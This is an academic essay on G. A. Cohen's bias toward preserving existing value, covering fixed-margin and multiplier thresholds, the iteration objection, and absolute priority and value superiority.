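# How much better a replacement must be to override the bias toward existing value

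## Cohen's bias toward existing value and the question he left open

A conservative bias, as moral philosophers use the term following G. A. Cohen, gives extra weight to keeping a valuable thing because it already exists, on top of the value it has. Someone with this bias would keep a fine old building even if demolishing it made room for a slightly finer one. Cohen thought this attitude was rational and right, but he also thought a large enough improvement could justify the loss, and he declined to say how large. The answer matters little when two buildings are nearly equal in merit, but far more when the replacement would be vastly better. The extreme case is a future in which artificial minds with better lives or greater achievements exist in place of humanity.

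Cohen was an unlikely author for such a view. He grew up among communists in Montreal, made his name as a Marxist and an egalitarian, and held a chair in political theory at All Souls College, Oxford, until he retired in 2008. He began writing in response to a proposal that the college accept outside money, as Michael Otsuka explains in the *Editor's Preface* (2012) to Cohen's posthumous collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*. A draft was circulating by 2007 under the title "A Truth in Conservatism". Cohen sent a finished version to his editors in March 2009, the year he died, and it was the last piece of philosophy he completed. It was published in 2011 in a volume honouring the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. That version replaced All Souls with an invented liberal arts college, because of a worry that critics would mock the argument as the parochial concern of an elite institution. Otsuka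 restored All Souls for the 2012 collection.

Cohen's bias toward existing value did not put him on the political right. According to McPherson's *Existential Conservatism* (2019), Cohen reserved "conservatism" with a small c for the wish to conserve existing value, and accused large-C Conservatism of conserving injustice.

### What the bias is

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes the attitude as "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value would replace it. In one of his examples, a collector owns a Tintoretto and can have a slightly better Picasso only if the Tintoretto is destroyed. (Selling it would not raise the question, since the Tintoretto would still exist.) A collector who cares only about the amount of aesthetic value in the world will make the exchange without regret. In the draft that Richard Chappell (2008) discussed in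 *The Question of Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that an owner who makes the swap happily does not cherish the Tintoretto at all. He appealed to a difference in how people use "value" and "cherish". A buyer can sensibly say, "I shall value this until something better comes along." If "cherish" replaces "value", the sentence may still be a correct prediction, but it cannot express a decision to cherish anything.

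Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, offer a tidier case. Michelangelo has carved his David from a uniquely rare material, and later sees that he could make an even more beautiful statue, an Eve, by destroying David and reusing the material. He is certain to succeed, and everybody agrees that Eve would be the better work. On Cohen's view, Michelangelo should keep David. The certainty matters because it rules out ordinary caution about promised improvements, which is a good reason to keep what one has but a different reason from Cohen's.

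Some improvements don't replace the thing they improve. Pugh and colleagues observe that All Souls has acquired plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still All Souls. Turning the chapel into a gym would be a different kind of change. Cohen wanted the college to keep its identity but not to stay exactly the same, so his bias concerns changes in which the old thing perishes or loses its identity.

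Cohen restricted the claim to things with "intrinsic value", the value a thing has in itself and apart from its consequences. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that this definition conflates two ideas. A dress that belonged to Princess Diana may be worth keeping for its own sake, but that value comes from its connection with her, not from the fabric. Cohen's argument needs only the broader idea of value that a thing has for its own sake and not as a means to something else, which philosophers call final value. Money has no final value. In Nebel's example, someone picks up a ten-dollar bill from the footpath just as one of their own flies out of their pocket and into the hands of the stranger who dropped the first. Neither person has any reason for regret. In these terms, Cohen's complaint about the happy owner of the Picasso is that the owner treated the painting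 as people rightly treat money, as something that can be replaced without regret.

### The three grounds

Most of the essay concerns the value of particular things. Someone who values a painting in this way cares about that very painting, not only about its beauty. The draft defends this attitude with an argument about regret. Things with intrinsic value are worthy of being cherished, and anyone who regards a thing as worth cherishing sees some reason to regret its destruction as such. But people who care only about value never have a reason to regret destruction as such. They can regret only that nothing equally good was put in the thing's place. Cohen concluded that people are right to be biased in favour of the valuable things that exist.

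Chappell called this argument the best objection to utilitarianism he had come across. He thought the first premise was the one to dispute, because perhaps a thing calls for cherishing only if somebody loves it or feels attached to it. Nebel agrees that people should care about valuable things and not just about the value in them, but he denies that a bias against replacement follows from that alone.

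Even if the argument works, it rules out only a bias of zero strength. An owner who felt a real but faint pang for the Tintoretto, but still swapped it for something one per cent better, would have a reason to regret the loss and would satisfy every premise.

Personal attachment is a separate reason to keep what exists. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress. The dress may have little or no value in itself, but a far more expensive one would be no substitute, because she did not get married in it. Cohen traced such attachments to a need to belong to something, which makes people need some things to belong to them. Personal attachment gives a reason only to the people who have it, whereas particular value is supposed to give everyone a reason, so even a stranger who has never cared for Venetian painting would have some reason to want the Tintoretto kept.

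Cohen's remaining ground for the bias is that people must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their own requirements. He called an attitude of universal mastery "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane", but mostly set the idea aside as too deep for the essay. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, reads it more plainly, as a point about contentment: people who are always looking for an upgrade may lead worse lives than people who enjoy what they have, even if the upgrades keep arriving. On either reading, it is hard to derive how much better a replacement must be, because the objection is to treating everything as open to replacement, and a person could accept a great deal as given and still make particular exchanges.

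### A bias with limits

The bias, as Cohen presented it, allows some replacement. In the 2007 draft, the conservative will not replace a valuable thing "even (within limits) by something more valuable". The parenthesis qualifies "by something more valuable", so the limits are on how much more valuable the other thing may be before the conservative should accept the replacement. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, likewise calls the bias non-absolute, and Pugh and colleagues call it defeasible, meaning that stronger reasons can outweigh it.

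Cohen's bias gives us a *pro tanto* reason to preserve existing valuable things, which means that it counts in favour of preserving them but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to help an injured stranger does the right thing but still owes the friend an apology. Pugh and colleagues imagine a family that has an old, arthritic dog, Jessie, and is offered a livelier puppy. If the family put Jessie down for the sake of the puppy, they would fail to value her properly. If she were blind, deaf and in pain, replacing her might be right, but the family should still lament losing her. We cannot tell from this lament how strong the bias is, because it is fitting whether the decision was narrow or easy.

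Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste" because conservatives give up value in order not to give up things that have value. How much value they give up depends on how much better a replacement must be to override the bias, which Cohen did not specify. Conservatives with a very weak bias would forgo only trivial improvements, while those with a very strong one might turn down improvements of almost any size.

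In the 2011 version of the essay, Cohen held that justice always trumps the bias, so a valuable institution has no claim to survive at justice's expense. He left open how much more value of other kinds is needed to override the bias. He also does not seem to have expected everyone to feel it equally. He held that every sane person has the conservative disposition to some degree, and that people like himself have a "sturdier form" of it, in a phrase McPherson quotes. If the degrees differ, some people may have too much or too little of it, and the essay gives no way to tell.

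### Ingredients and proportions

Cohen deliberately left this question open. Near the start of the draft, he asked readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism in practice when it conflicts with other truths. He explained that philosophers like him are mainly interested in "what ingredients should go into the cake", and much less in how much of each to use.

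In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, Harry Brighouse (2007) warmly recommended the paper but disagreed with that remark. He granted Cohen that what to do in actual circumstances depends on how institutions work and on informed predictions about the effects of policies, and that philosophers have no special knowledge of either. But he argued that how much one value weighs against another is surely a philosophical question, and that the answer is the sort of thing people want from philosophy when they have to act. In the comments, he added that most of political philosophy is really about working out such weights.

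The philosopher Thomas Hurka replied in the same discussion that Cohen had merged two claims. The first is that philosophers take no interest in how values weigh against each other. Hurka thought this was false, since philosophers have written plenty about equality against utility, or virtue against pleasure. The second is that they take no interest in *exactly* how values weigh against each other, and here he thought Cohen might be right. Hurka also suggested putting the matter in terms of ability. Philosophers may be good at formulating the general ways in which values could compare, and perhaps at choosing between them. They can say, he wrote, picking up another commenter's joke about the cake, that 99 per cent sugar is out. Exact comparisons require judgement sensitive to context, which philosophical training may not improve and could even damage. Chris Armstrong added a related worry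 that social conditions vary so much that the more specific a recipe is, the less often it will apply.

Hurka's division fits the conservative bias well. Nobody could defend a claim that the Picasso must be exactly 37 per cent better than the Tintoretto, but argument can make progress on the general question of whether the required improvement is a set amount, grows with the worth of the existing thing, or has no upper bound. Brighouse is right that this general question belongs to philosophy. Answering it may also be most of what anyone needs when the replacement is enormously better, because a good enough replacement will meet any finite requirement.

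### The question in symbols

Let *e* be the final value of the existing thing and *r* the final value of its replacement, both measured on a common scale before any bias is applied. These values exclude side effects such as the grief of people who loved the old thing, which would count against the exchange on almost any moral theory, including those that reject Cohen's bias. Suppose also that we know for certain how the replacement will turn out.

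A person without the bias should replace the existing thing whenever *r* is greater than *e*, and has no reason to prefer either when the two are equal. Cohen's conservative has reason to keep the existing thing when the two are equal, and even when *r* is slightly greater. The threshold, which is the lowest value of a replacement that overrides the bias, is somewhere above *e*.

In Bader's inequality, the gain from the exchange, *r* − *e*, must exceed Δ, the extra value that the existing thing has as a particular. The replacement must therefore be worth more than *e* + Δ. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the Tintoretto is worth 100 and the Picasso 102. If Δ is 1, the exchange should go ahead despite the bias, so Cohen's verdict against the exchange requires a Δ of at least 2. If Δ is 50, the collector should also turn down a Picasso worth 140 but accept one worth 160. Cohen's cases involve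 a "slightly better" painting and a "merely somewhat better" statue, which shows only that Δ is larger than a small difference. His phrase "within limits" implies that Δ is finite, but he doesn't specify how large it is.

The inequality makes sense only if the extra weight and the value of the replacement are commensurable, meaning that they can be compared on one scale. Bader infers this from the fact that the bias is not absolute. A rough scale would be enough, though for replacements near the threshold, neither keeping the existing thing nor replacing it would be clearly right.

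Bader also asked whether the size of the bias depends on the existing thing's intrinsic value and, if so, how. It can hardly depend on it in the case of the wedding dress, because *e* may be close to zero while the bride's reason to keep the dress is strong. It might in the case of the Tintoretto, where the simplest candidates for the threshold are *e* plus a fixed amount and *e* times a fixed number.

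## Fixed margins and multipliers

A fixed margin allows replacement only if the replacement's value, *r*, exceeds the existing thing's value, *e*, by more than a set amount, *m*, so that *r* > *e* + *m*. A multiplier allows replacement only if *r* > *k* × *e*, where *k* is greater than 1. Both fit Bader's inequality, in which the gain has to exceed Δ. Δ is *m* for a fixed margin and (*k* − 1) × *e* for a multiplier, so a multiplier's bias grows in proportion to the value of what would be lost. Both rules are bounded, unlike absolute priority, because a replacement of high enough finite value always satisfies them.

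A multiplier can also be expressed as a discount on the replacement. Someone who discounts the value of every replacement by one sixth will make an exchange only if 5/6 × *r* is greater than *e*. Multiplying both sides by 6/5 gives *r* > 1.2 × *e*, so a discount of one sixth is the same rule as a multiplier of 1.2. The percentage discount is easy to confuse with the percentage added by the multiplier, but the two differ. A discount of 20 per cent corresponds to a multiplier of 1.25, and a multiplier of 3 corresponds to a discount of two thirds.

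Quigley suggests modelling conservatism as "a kind of multiplier". In his example, an ordinary conservative treats a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it objectively is, while someone who treats it as 3 times as valuable is an extreme conservative and therefore indefensible. He derives neither figure, adds "or whatever" after the 3, and admits that, like Cohen, he has said little about how strong the bias should be. His one firm constraint is that "we should not pass up very large improvements". A multiplier of 3 can meet that constraint, because it still allows any replacement that is more than three times as valuable. To show that 3 is too high, he would have to show that a tripling in value is already a very large improvement, which is far from obvious for some things, such as a friend.

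Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, gives separate weights to the reason to preserve a thing and the reason to create it. For a historic building, say, the weights are 98 and 90, while for its modern rival both are 95. If neither building existed, we should build the modern one. Once the historic one stands, it should stay, because 98 exceeds 95. If a thing's value equals the weight of the reason to create it, the historic building is worth 90 and the threshold for replacing it is 98, a margin of 8 or a multiplier of about 1.09. If value equals the average of the two weights, which Sass also considers, the building is worth 94 and the margin is only 4.

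Sass chose the weights to show a pattern, and he says the gaps can vary from case to case. He thinks there may be no gap for cinemas and theme parks. We can't determine which rule is right from one building, because any single threshold fits both some margin and some multiplier. To distinguish the rules, we have to compare existing things of different value. With a margin of 5 and a multiplier of 1.2, the thresholds are as follows.

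| Worth of the existing thing | Threshold with a margin of 5 | Threshold with a multiplier of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 12 |
| 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 105 | 120 |

The two thresholds are equal when *e* equals *m* ÷ (*k* − 1), which here is 25. The margin is the stricter rule below that value, and the multiplier is stricter above it. A margin of 5 requires a 50 per cent improvement on something worth 10, a 5 per cent improvement on something worth 100, and a 0.05 per cent improvement on something worth 10,000.

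Cohen's examples are mostly of great things, such as a Tintoretto or an old college, which is awkward for a fixed margin. A margin of 20 would protect a Tintoretto worth 100 as much as the multiplier does. But with the same margin, a minor sketch worth 2 could be replaced only by something worth more than 22, or eleven times as much, and few people are that attached to minor sketches.

The multiplier gives no protection to the bride's wedding dress if the dress has no value in itself, but Quigley wants his account to cover such things. His examples include Cohen's favourite pencil eraser, which Cohen did not think especially valuable, and he says that the nature of the bias does not seem to vary with the object's own value. He also counts attachment to a bad law as conservatism. If the law is worth −10, multiplying by 1.2 makes it −12, which is an extra reason to repeal it. So the multiplier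 is a poor model of Quigley's own view, at least for things that are not good in themselves. He briefly suggests a model closer to a fixed margin, on which a conservative puts up with a certain degree of harm before even starting to deliberate about a change.

The rules can be combined. A reader commenting on the blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* proposed a penalty for replacement that starts at a fixed amount and increases with the value of what is replaced. Under this rule, a replacement is justified only if *r* > *k* × *e* + *m*. With the same numbers, the thresholds are 17, 35 and 125, and a replacement for something of no value must still be worth more than 5.

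### Units and zeros

The size of a fixed margin depends on the unit of value. If we measure value in units a tenth of the size, a painting worth 100 is now worth 1,000, and a margin of 5 has to become 50 for the verdicts to stay the same. The multiplier stays at 1.2 whatever the unit.

A multiplier needs a true zero. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, illustrates this with temperature. A reading of 90 degrees Fahrenheit is twice a reading of 45, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2 and 7.2, a ratio of more than four. Neither ratio measures how many times hotter one day is than the other, because each scale puts its zero at a different, arbitrary point. The psychologist S. S. Stevens reserved the name "ratio scale" for scales with an absolute zero, in a 1946 passage that Open Measure's *Ratio Scale (Dictionary Entry)* quotes. The only permissible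 change to such a scale is multiplying its values by a constant, as in converting inches to feet.

Without a true zero, a multiplier can give different answers for the same exchange. If an existing thing is worth 10 and its replacement 13, a multiplier of 1.2 sets the threshold at 12, so the exchange goes ahead. Adding 100 to every value changes nothing of substance if the zero is arbitrary, but it raises the threshold to 132, and the replacement, now worth 113, falls short. A fixed margin gives the same answer on both scales because the gap is still 3.

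Whether value has a true zero depends on what we are valuing. For a life, the natural zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. For a painting, it might be one that makes the world no better by existing, which is vaguer but still usable. The difficulty is worse on a view that Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, thinks worth considering. On this view, options are good or bad only by comparison with some baseline, and the baseline for decisions is the status quo. The status quo then has a value of zero, so a multiplier produces no bias, while a margin still allows a change only if it is an improvement of more than *m*.

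A defender of the multiplier can reply that a unit of value is also hard to find. People can perhaps judge that one altarpiece is one and a half times as good as another. It is much harder to judge whether the gap between the altarpieces is larger than the gap between two constitutions, as a single margin for both would require. A multiplier requires only ratios within each kind, unless the replacement is a different kind of thing from what it replaces. In Sass's example of a cathedral that could be replaced by a theme park, both rules need a common scale.

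### One thing or ten

Suppose a street has ten old houses worth 10 each, and a developer offers to replace them all. With a margin of 5, the developer may replace each house only with something worth more than 15, so the new houses must be worth more than 150 in total. If the street counts as a single thing worth 100, the new street must be worth more than 105. With a multiplier of 1.2, the threshold is 120 either way, because multiplying each house's value by 1.2 and adding the results gives the same total as multiplying the street's value by 1.2.

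Under a fixed margin, much depends on how we count what is being replaced. The developer will count streets, while the preservation society will count houses or even porches. It is hard to believe that the choice of unit makes the case for demolition stronger or weaker.

Grouping can still matter under a multiplier when the gains are uneven. If nine of the new houses are worth 11 and the tenth is worth 100, the package is worth 199 and easily passes, although nine of the ten exchanges would fail on their own. This seems right, because if the developer offers all or nothing, the town has to judge the package as a whole. If the town can choose which houses to replace, it should accept only the new house worth 100 and keep the other nine existing houses.

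Bader noticed that the choice between a fixed margin and a multiplier also matters when nothing is being replaced. If there is a fire, a conservative may have time to save either one painting worth 100 or ten sketches worth 9 each, 90 in total. A fixed margin of 5 per item raises the painting to 105 and the sketches to 140, so the conservative saves the sketches. A multiplier of 1.2 keeps the painting ahead, 120 to 108.

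A bias that grows faster than a thing's value goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the extra weight for a thing of value *e* is *e*² ÷ 500. A painting worth 100 then scores 120, while eleven sketches worth 10 each score a total of 112.2, even though the sketches are worth more altogether. Only a bias proportional to value always favours rescuing the more valuable pile. Bader presents biases that aren't proportional as another way conservatism can be, in Cohen's phrase, an expensive taste.

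For works of art and buildings, I think most readers will find this a good argument for the multiplier.

The counting problem does not arise for people, because ten people cannot be counted as one. A fixed margin also gives each person the same protection, whereas a multiplier of 1.2 gives 20 units to someone whose life is worth 100 and 2 units to someone whose life is worth 10. A rule that protects happy people ten times as much as unhappy ones is hard to defend.

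Chappell's *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008) describes an example from a workshop where Cohen discussed his paper. Swapping one rosebush for another of similar beauty seems harmless, but changing the whole garden seems a real loss. Neither rule fits this example as it stands. If the garden is just ten bushes worth 10 each, a fixed margin of 5 requires a total gain of 50 from ten separate swaps but only 5 from replacing the garden as a whole, which is backwards. A multiplier of 1.2 requires a gain of 20 either way. The multiplier can accommodate the example if the garden has value that its bushes lack, such as its design. Replacing a garden worth 150 would then require a gain of 30. Cohen preferred to explain away the judgement that swapping a single bush is harmless.

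### Improvement by small steps

Suppose the owner of a painting worth 100 receives a series of offers, each for a painting worth 10 per cent more than the one they own at the time. With a multiplier of 1.2, the owner should turn down every offer. Yet accepting two would leave them with a painting worth 121, and accepting ten would leave them with one worth about 259. If either of those paintings were offered directly for the original, the owner should accept, because both are worth more than the threshold of 120.

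This is not yet a contradiction. The single exchange destroys one painting and the series destroys ten, and a conservative is supposed to care about that. But we can work out how much the losses add up to. Under a multiplier, each loss in effect costs (*k* − 1) times the value destroyed. Let each step multiply the value by *g*, and let there be *n* steps. The paintings destroyed are worth *e*, *ge*, *g*²*e* and so on, up to *g*ⁿ⁻¹*e*. Then:

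- Total cost = (*k* − 1) × *e* × (1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ⁿ⁻¹) = (*k* − 1) × *e* × (*g*ⁿ − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1)
- Total gain = *e* × (*g*ⁿ − 1)
- Total cost ÷ total gain = (*k* − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1)

The starting value and the number of steps cancel out of the ratio of cost to gain. With *k* = 1.2 and *g* = 1.1, the cost is always twice the gain (0.2 ÷ 0.1). In the owner's case, the gain is 159 and the cost is 319. The direct exchange brings the same gain at a cost of 20. With steps of 1 per cent, the same gain would take about 96 steps, and the cost would be twenty times the gain.

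So a multiplier rules out a chain of 10 per cent steps however good the final result. Because the penalty for replacement is always twice the gain, the net loss equals the gain, and a better final result counts as a larger loss. A hundred steps would raise the value from 100 to nearly 1.4 million, but would count as a net loss of nearly 1.4 million.

When improvements are proportional, their total gain can eventually exceed the losses from a fixed margin. If the starting value is 10, the margin is 5 and each step improves the value by 10 per cent, the first step gains 1 and loses 5. The loss per step stays at 5 while the gains grow, and by the twenty-ninth step the total gain exceeds the total loss. The losses are permanent only in a chain whose steps all gain less than 5.

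### The iteration objection

An anonymous commenter on *The Question of Conservatism* raised the same objection without the algebra. Suppose we exchanged our loved ones for improved ones an astronomical number of times, until the people at the end were ecstatically happy and had more or less created a utopia on their own. Cohen's view would seem to condemn the process because it repeats something bad so many times. The commenter took this as a sign that the intuition behind the view is just status quo bias.

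*Against Conservatism About Value* turns the objection into a dilemma about how long a loss stays bad. If it is bad only at the moment of replacement, a large enough gain will outweigh it. In the post's example, replacing a child is a loss of 1,000 units and the new child would be happier by 1,500, so the parents should make the exchange, a conclusion conservatives would probably reject. If the loss stays bad for as long as the original would have lasted, it grows along with the gain. The post then compares one person who lives forever with a series of people, each replaced after a century by someone slightly happier. On this view, every replacement makes things worse, so the series must be worse than the single immortal, even once it has reached something like utopia.

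A one-off cost of 1,000 units is a fixed margin, while a cost that lasts as long as the thing would have lasted works much like a multiplier. One reader replied that conservatives should be moderates who object only to replacement for marginal improvements. This is a fair answer to the example of the child, since Cohen always accepted limits, but it doesn't address the series, where every improvement is marginal.

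Another reader thought the immortal's world really was better, because an endless life contains far more happiness than any one of the short lives. This compares the immortal with each successor separately, but the successors together have more happiness than the immortal over the same period. The reply therefore works only for someone who refuses to add up happiness across people, and such a person doesn't need a conservative bias to favor the immortal's world.

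A better reply is that, to have any effect, the bias must apply only to things that exist whichever option the owner takes, which is how Bader reads Cohen's use of "existing". Bader points out that the replacement, once it exists, will also have a claim to be kept. If we counted that claim in advance, the bias would make no difference, because *k* × *r* > *k* × *e* is the same condition as *r* > *e*, and adding *m* to both sides changes nothing either. Chappell makes a similar distinction in the comments on *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, where he says that we should presumably pick the best among merely hypothetical alternatives.

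If the owner chooses between keeping the painting and committing to all ten exchanges, the nine paintings in between get no extra weight, because they exist only if the owner commits. The loss is 20 and the gain is 159, so the plan passes. On this view, 319 is the total loss for someone who counts each loss as it comes.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, it is tolerable for paintings, but the objection was about loved ones, and always intending people to be temporary does not make it acceptable to create nine of them and discard each in turn. Second, the owner may be unable to carry out the plan. At the ninth painting only one exchange remains, and the rule forbids it because it offers only 10 per cent. An owner who foresees this at the eighth painting will know that the next exchange would be the last, and will refuse it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange, so an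 owner who cannot make a binding commitment never makes the first one.

The speed of the exchanges may matter too. Quigley thinks attachment takes time to form and fades after a loss, so if the exchanges came quickly, nobody would have grown attached to the intermediate paintings and only the first loss would matter much. This reasoning does not apply to a replacement every century, which leaves time for attachment to form.

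A more radical defence rejects the post's explicit assumption that "better than" is transitive, meaning that when one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Nebel discusses the philosopher Larry Temkin's reasons for doubting this. A long life with two years of excruciating torture seems better than an equally long life with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of torture milder still. If the sequence continues, the last life contains only an extra mosquito bite or so each month. That life seems far better than the first, although every step seemed to be for the worse. The iteration objection has the same structure. If transitivity fails, a conservative can condemn every step and still prefer the end to the beginning. Nebel says he is not certain that we should keep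 transitivity, but rejecting it is a drastic way to defend a rule about paintings.

The conservative may be able to answer this objection. Reaching a painting worth 259 through ten exchanges involves nine more losses than reaching it through one, so the conservative can consistently call the final state splendid and the way there too destructive. The size of the penalty is still hard to believe, though, since under a multiplier it grows as fast as the improvement does. A defender could count later losses in a chain for less, or cap the total, but then the multiplier alone would no longer determine whether a replacement is justified.

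The anonymous commenter also raised the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, on which, as the commenter put it, our loved ones are in some sense replaced every second. If so, *g* is close to 1, each replacement gains almost nothing, and the losses accumulate endlessly. Cohen's distinction between changing a thing and replacing it is the natural answer, but a great deal then depends on that distinction. If the same thing survives a hundred or so improvements of 1 per cent, nothing is lost, but if each improvement replaces it with a new thing, the losses are twenty times the gains.

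### Why neither rule leads to a cycle

Preferences that depend on what already exists can look incoherent. Nebel describes someone who prefers *x* to *y* when *x* exists, and *y* to *x* when *y* exists. A familiar worry is that a trader could lead this person from *x* to *y* and back again, charging a small fee each time.

Neither rule allows a series of exchanges to return to its starting point. If the existing thing has positive value, *k* × *e* is greater than *e*, and *e* + *m* is always greater than *e*. Every permitted exchange therefore leads to something strictly more valuable, and returning to the start would require the first thing to be more valuable than itself. Suppose *x* is worth 100, *y* is worth 105, and the multiplier is 1.2. The owner of *x* would exchange it only for something worth at least 120, and the owner of *y* only for something worth at least 126. The preference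 between *x* and *y* therefore reverses depending on which one a person owns, but both owners keep what they have.

The main danger is that an owner gets stuck with the worse of two replacements. Bader imagines two possible replacements, of which only the better one clears the threshold. Say the existing painting is worth 100 and the alternatives are worth 115 and 130. The owner should choose the one worth 130. If the owner takes the one worth 115 by mistake, the threshold rises to 138. The painting worth 130 no longer clears it, so keeping the one worth 115 doesn't count as a mistake.

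With a multiplier, the proof that there are no cycles fails for bad things. Bader asks whether a bias toward existing good things should come with a bias against existing bad ones, and a multiplier produces one automatically. If the existing thing is worth −10, a multiplier of 1.2 sets the threshold at −12, so the rule permits a replacement worth −11, which is worse. From −11 the threshold is −13.2, so the rule permits a move to −13, and so on. It also permits a move from −11 back to −10, which creates a cycle the trader can charge fees on. A fixed margin avoids the cycle but protects bad things as much as good ones. With a margin of 5, something worth −10 would stay unless its replacement were worth more than −5. Cohen restricted his bias to things that have value, and both rules need that restriction.

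## Absolute priority and priority up to a threshold

Under absolute priority, unlike under a margin or a multiplier, the owner of something worth *e* should keep it no matter how large *r* is. A bias that only breaks ties is the opposite extreme. Someone with this bias keeps the existing thing when *r* equals *e* but replaces it whenever *r* is even slightly greater.

Cohen's view lies between absolute priority for existing value and a bias that only breaks ties, since his bias can outweigh a small gain but not every gain. Sass gives a reason to doubt that the bias should only break ties. Suppose an old building and its modern rival are equally valuable, counting every cost and benefit, and we have stronger reason to keep the old one. It would be strange if the verdict flipped because the new building was 0.1 units more valuable, or 0.01, or 0.001. Any reason with ordinary weight should outweigh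 a small enough gain. For the bias to only break ties, value would need absolute priority over existence, so that even the smallest gain defeated any reason to keep what exists. That is just as extreme as giving existence absolute priority over value.

We can't tell which bias a person has from how they compare things of equal value. Quigley discusses a test that the philosopher O'Brien proposed, in which time stretches endlessly in both directions. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and perishes at a certain moment. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both, but only the first history contains a loss. A preference for the second history is some evidence of a conservative bias. But that preference fits a tie-breaking bias and absolute priority equally well. Quigley also isn't sure there is anything odd about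 a person who has no preference.

### The case for absolute priority

Cohen's remarks about cherishing seem to support a stronger conclusion than he wanted. In a passage Sass quotes, he wrote that we devalue the things we have if we keep them only until something "even slightly more valuable" comes along. The complaint seems to apply even without the word "slightly". An owner who would give up the Tintoretto only for a painting three times as good is harder to satisfy than one who would swap it for the Picasso, but would still trade it. Quigley uses the example of a spouse, which he admits is a cliché. People should love their spouses as they are and not stand ready to leave for someone with similar but better features. A husband's promise to stay unless he met somebody at least ten times better would not reassure his wife, even though the threshold is high.

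If cherishing something means being unwilling to trade it for any amount of value, then cherishing is compatible with absolute priority but not with a bounded bias, which a sufficiently better replacement could override. Absolute priority also means the conservative doesn't have to specify how much better a replacement must be.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, trace rankings of this kind back at least to Francis Hutcheson, who wrote in the eighteenth century that a short exercise of virtue is incomparably more valuable than the most lasting sensual pleasure. Derek Parfit compared a "Century of Ecstasy" with a "Drab Eternity", an endless life whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. He granted that each day of the eternity would have some value for him, but claimed that no amount of this value could be as good for him as the century. If he is right, perhaps keeping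 a Tintoretto can likewise outrank replacing it with a better painting, however much better the replacement is.

The argument from cherishing goes too far, though. Parents might sell a house they cherish to pay for their child's surgery, and nobody would say they had only been keeping it until something better came along. Cherishing a thing seems compatible with giving it up, but not with treating it as a candidate for an upgrade.

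An idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz could capture this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontological Ethics* explains, a norm can both supply a reason and remove the force that other considerations would normally have. A faithful husband disregards the charms of other women rather than weighing them and finding them insufficient. A conservative could likewise disregard the greater beauty of the Picasso, and then no amount of it would matter. But this gives the Tintoretto priority only over the excluded considerations, so other needs could still justify its loss. It also departs from Cohen, who gave the improvement some weight.

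### The spectrum argument

Suppose a collection holds a thousand drawings, ranked from a masterpiece to a doodle, each only slightly less valuable than the one before it. If absolute priority covers them all, no gain could justify destroying even the doodle. If it covers only the better ones, there must be a cutoff between two neighbours, say numbers 400 and 401. Nothing could then justify replacing number 400, but a sufficiently better drawing would justify replacing number 401, although hardly anybody can tell which is finer. The conservative can make the change less abrupt by having the required improvement rise steeply near the cutoff, so that number 401 can be replaced only by a drawing a million times better. But because the ranking is finite, there must still be two neighbours such that some gain would justify replacing one and no gain would justify replacing the other.

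Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that there must be some kind of break wherever one good outranks any quantity of another. Most goods can be outweighed by enough of another. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen will probably choose Copenhagen if it comes with enough extra days. One good is *strongly superior* to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is *weakly superior* if some large enough number of units of it is better than any number of units of the other.

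Absolute priority implies that saving a Tintoretto from destruction is strongly superior to sparing a painting a faint scratch, since no number of spared scratches would justify the loss. Between these two goods lies a long series of others, such as saving a painting from near-total ruin, from a large tear, from a small tear, from a long scratch, from a scratch a millimetre shorter, and so on. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that at least one good in such a series must be weakly superior to the next. For example, sparing a thousand paintings a 41-millimetre scratch might be better than sparing even a trillion paintings a 40-millimetre scratch.

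The proof starts with three goods, A, B and C. Suppose A is weakly superior to C, so that ten units of A, say, are better than any number of units of C. If A is not weakly superior to B, then some number of units of B, perhaps 500, must be at least as good as the ten units of A. Those 500 units of B are therefore also better than any number of units of C, which makes B weakly superior to C. So either A is weakly superior to B or B is weakly superior to C. In a longer series, we can repeat this reasoning until we reach two neighbours, the first of which is weakly superior to the second.

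Strong superiority can hold between the first and last goods in a series without holding between any neighbours. In Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's example, the first units of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each extra unit of a good adds half as much value as the unit before it. The total value of the last good always stays below 4 (2 + 1 + ½ + …), so one unit of the first good outweighs any amount of it. But the total for the middle good can approach 6, so enough of it outweighs one unit of the first, and enough of the last good outweighs one unit of the middle one. Weak superiority still holds between neighbours, because two units of the first good are worth 7.5, more than any amount of the middle good, and two units of the middle good are worth 4.5, more than any amount of the last.

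This escape works only if extra units add less and less value, so that sparing the thousandth painting a scratch matters far less than sparing the first. Many people will reject that, because the thousandth painting is as fine as the first. Suppose instead that replacing one part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse, a principle called independence. If ten units of each good are always at least as good as one unit of the good above it, then 100 units are at least as good as one unit two steps up, and 1,000 are at least as good as one unit three steps up. However long the series, some finite number of units of the last good would be at least as good as one unit of the first. So under independence, the first good can be strongly superior to the last only if some good in the series is strongly superior to the next one down.

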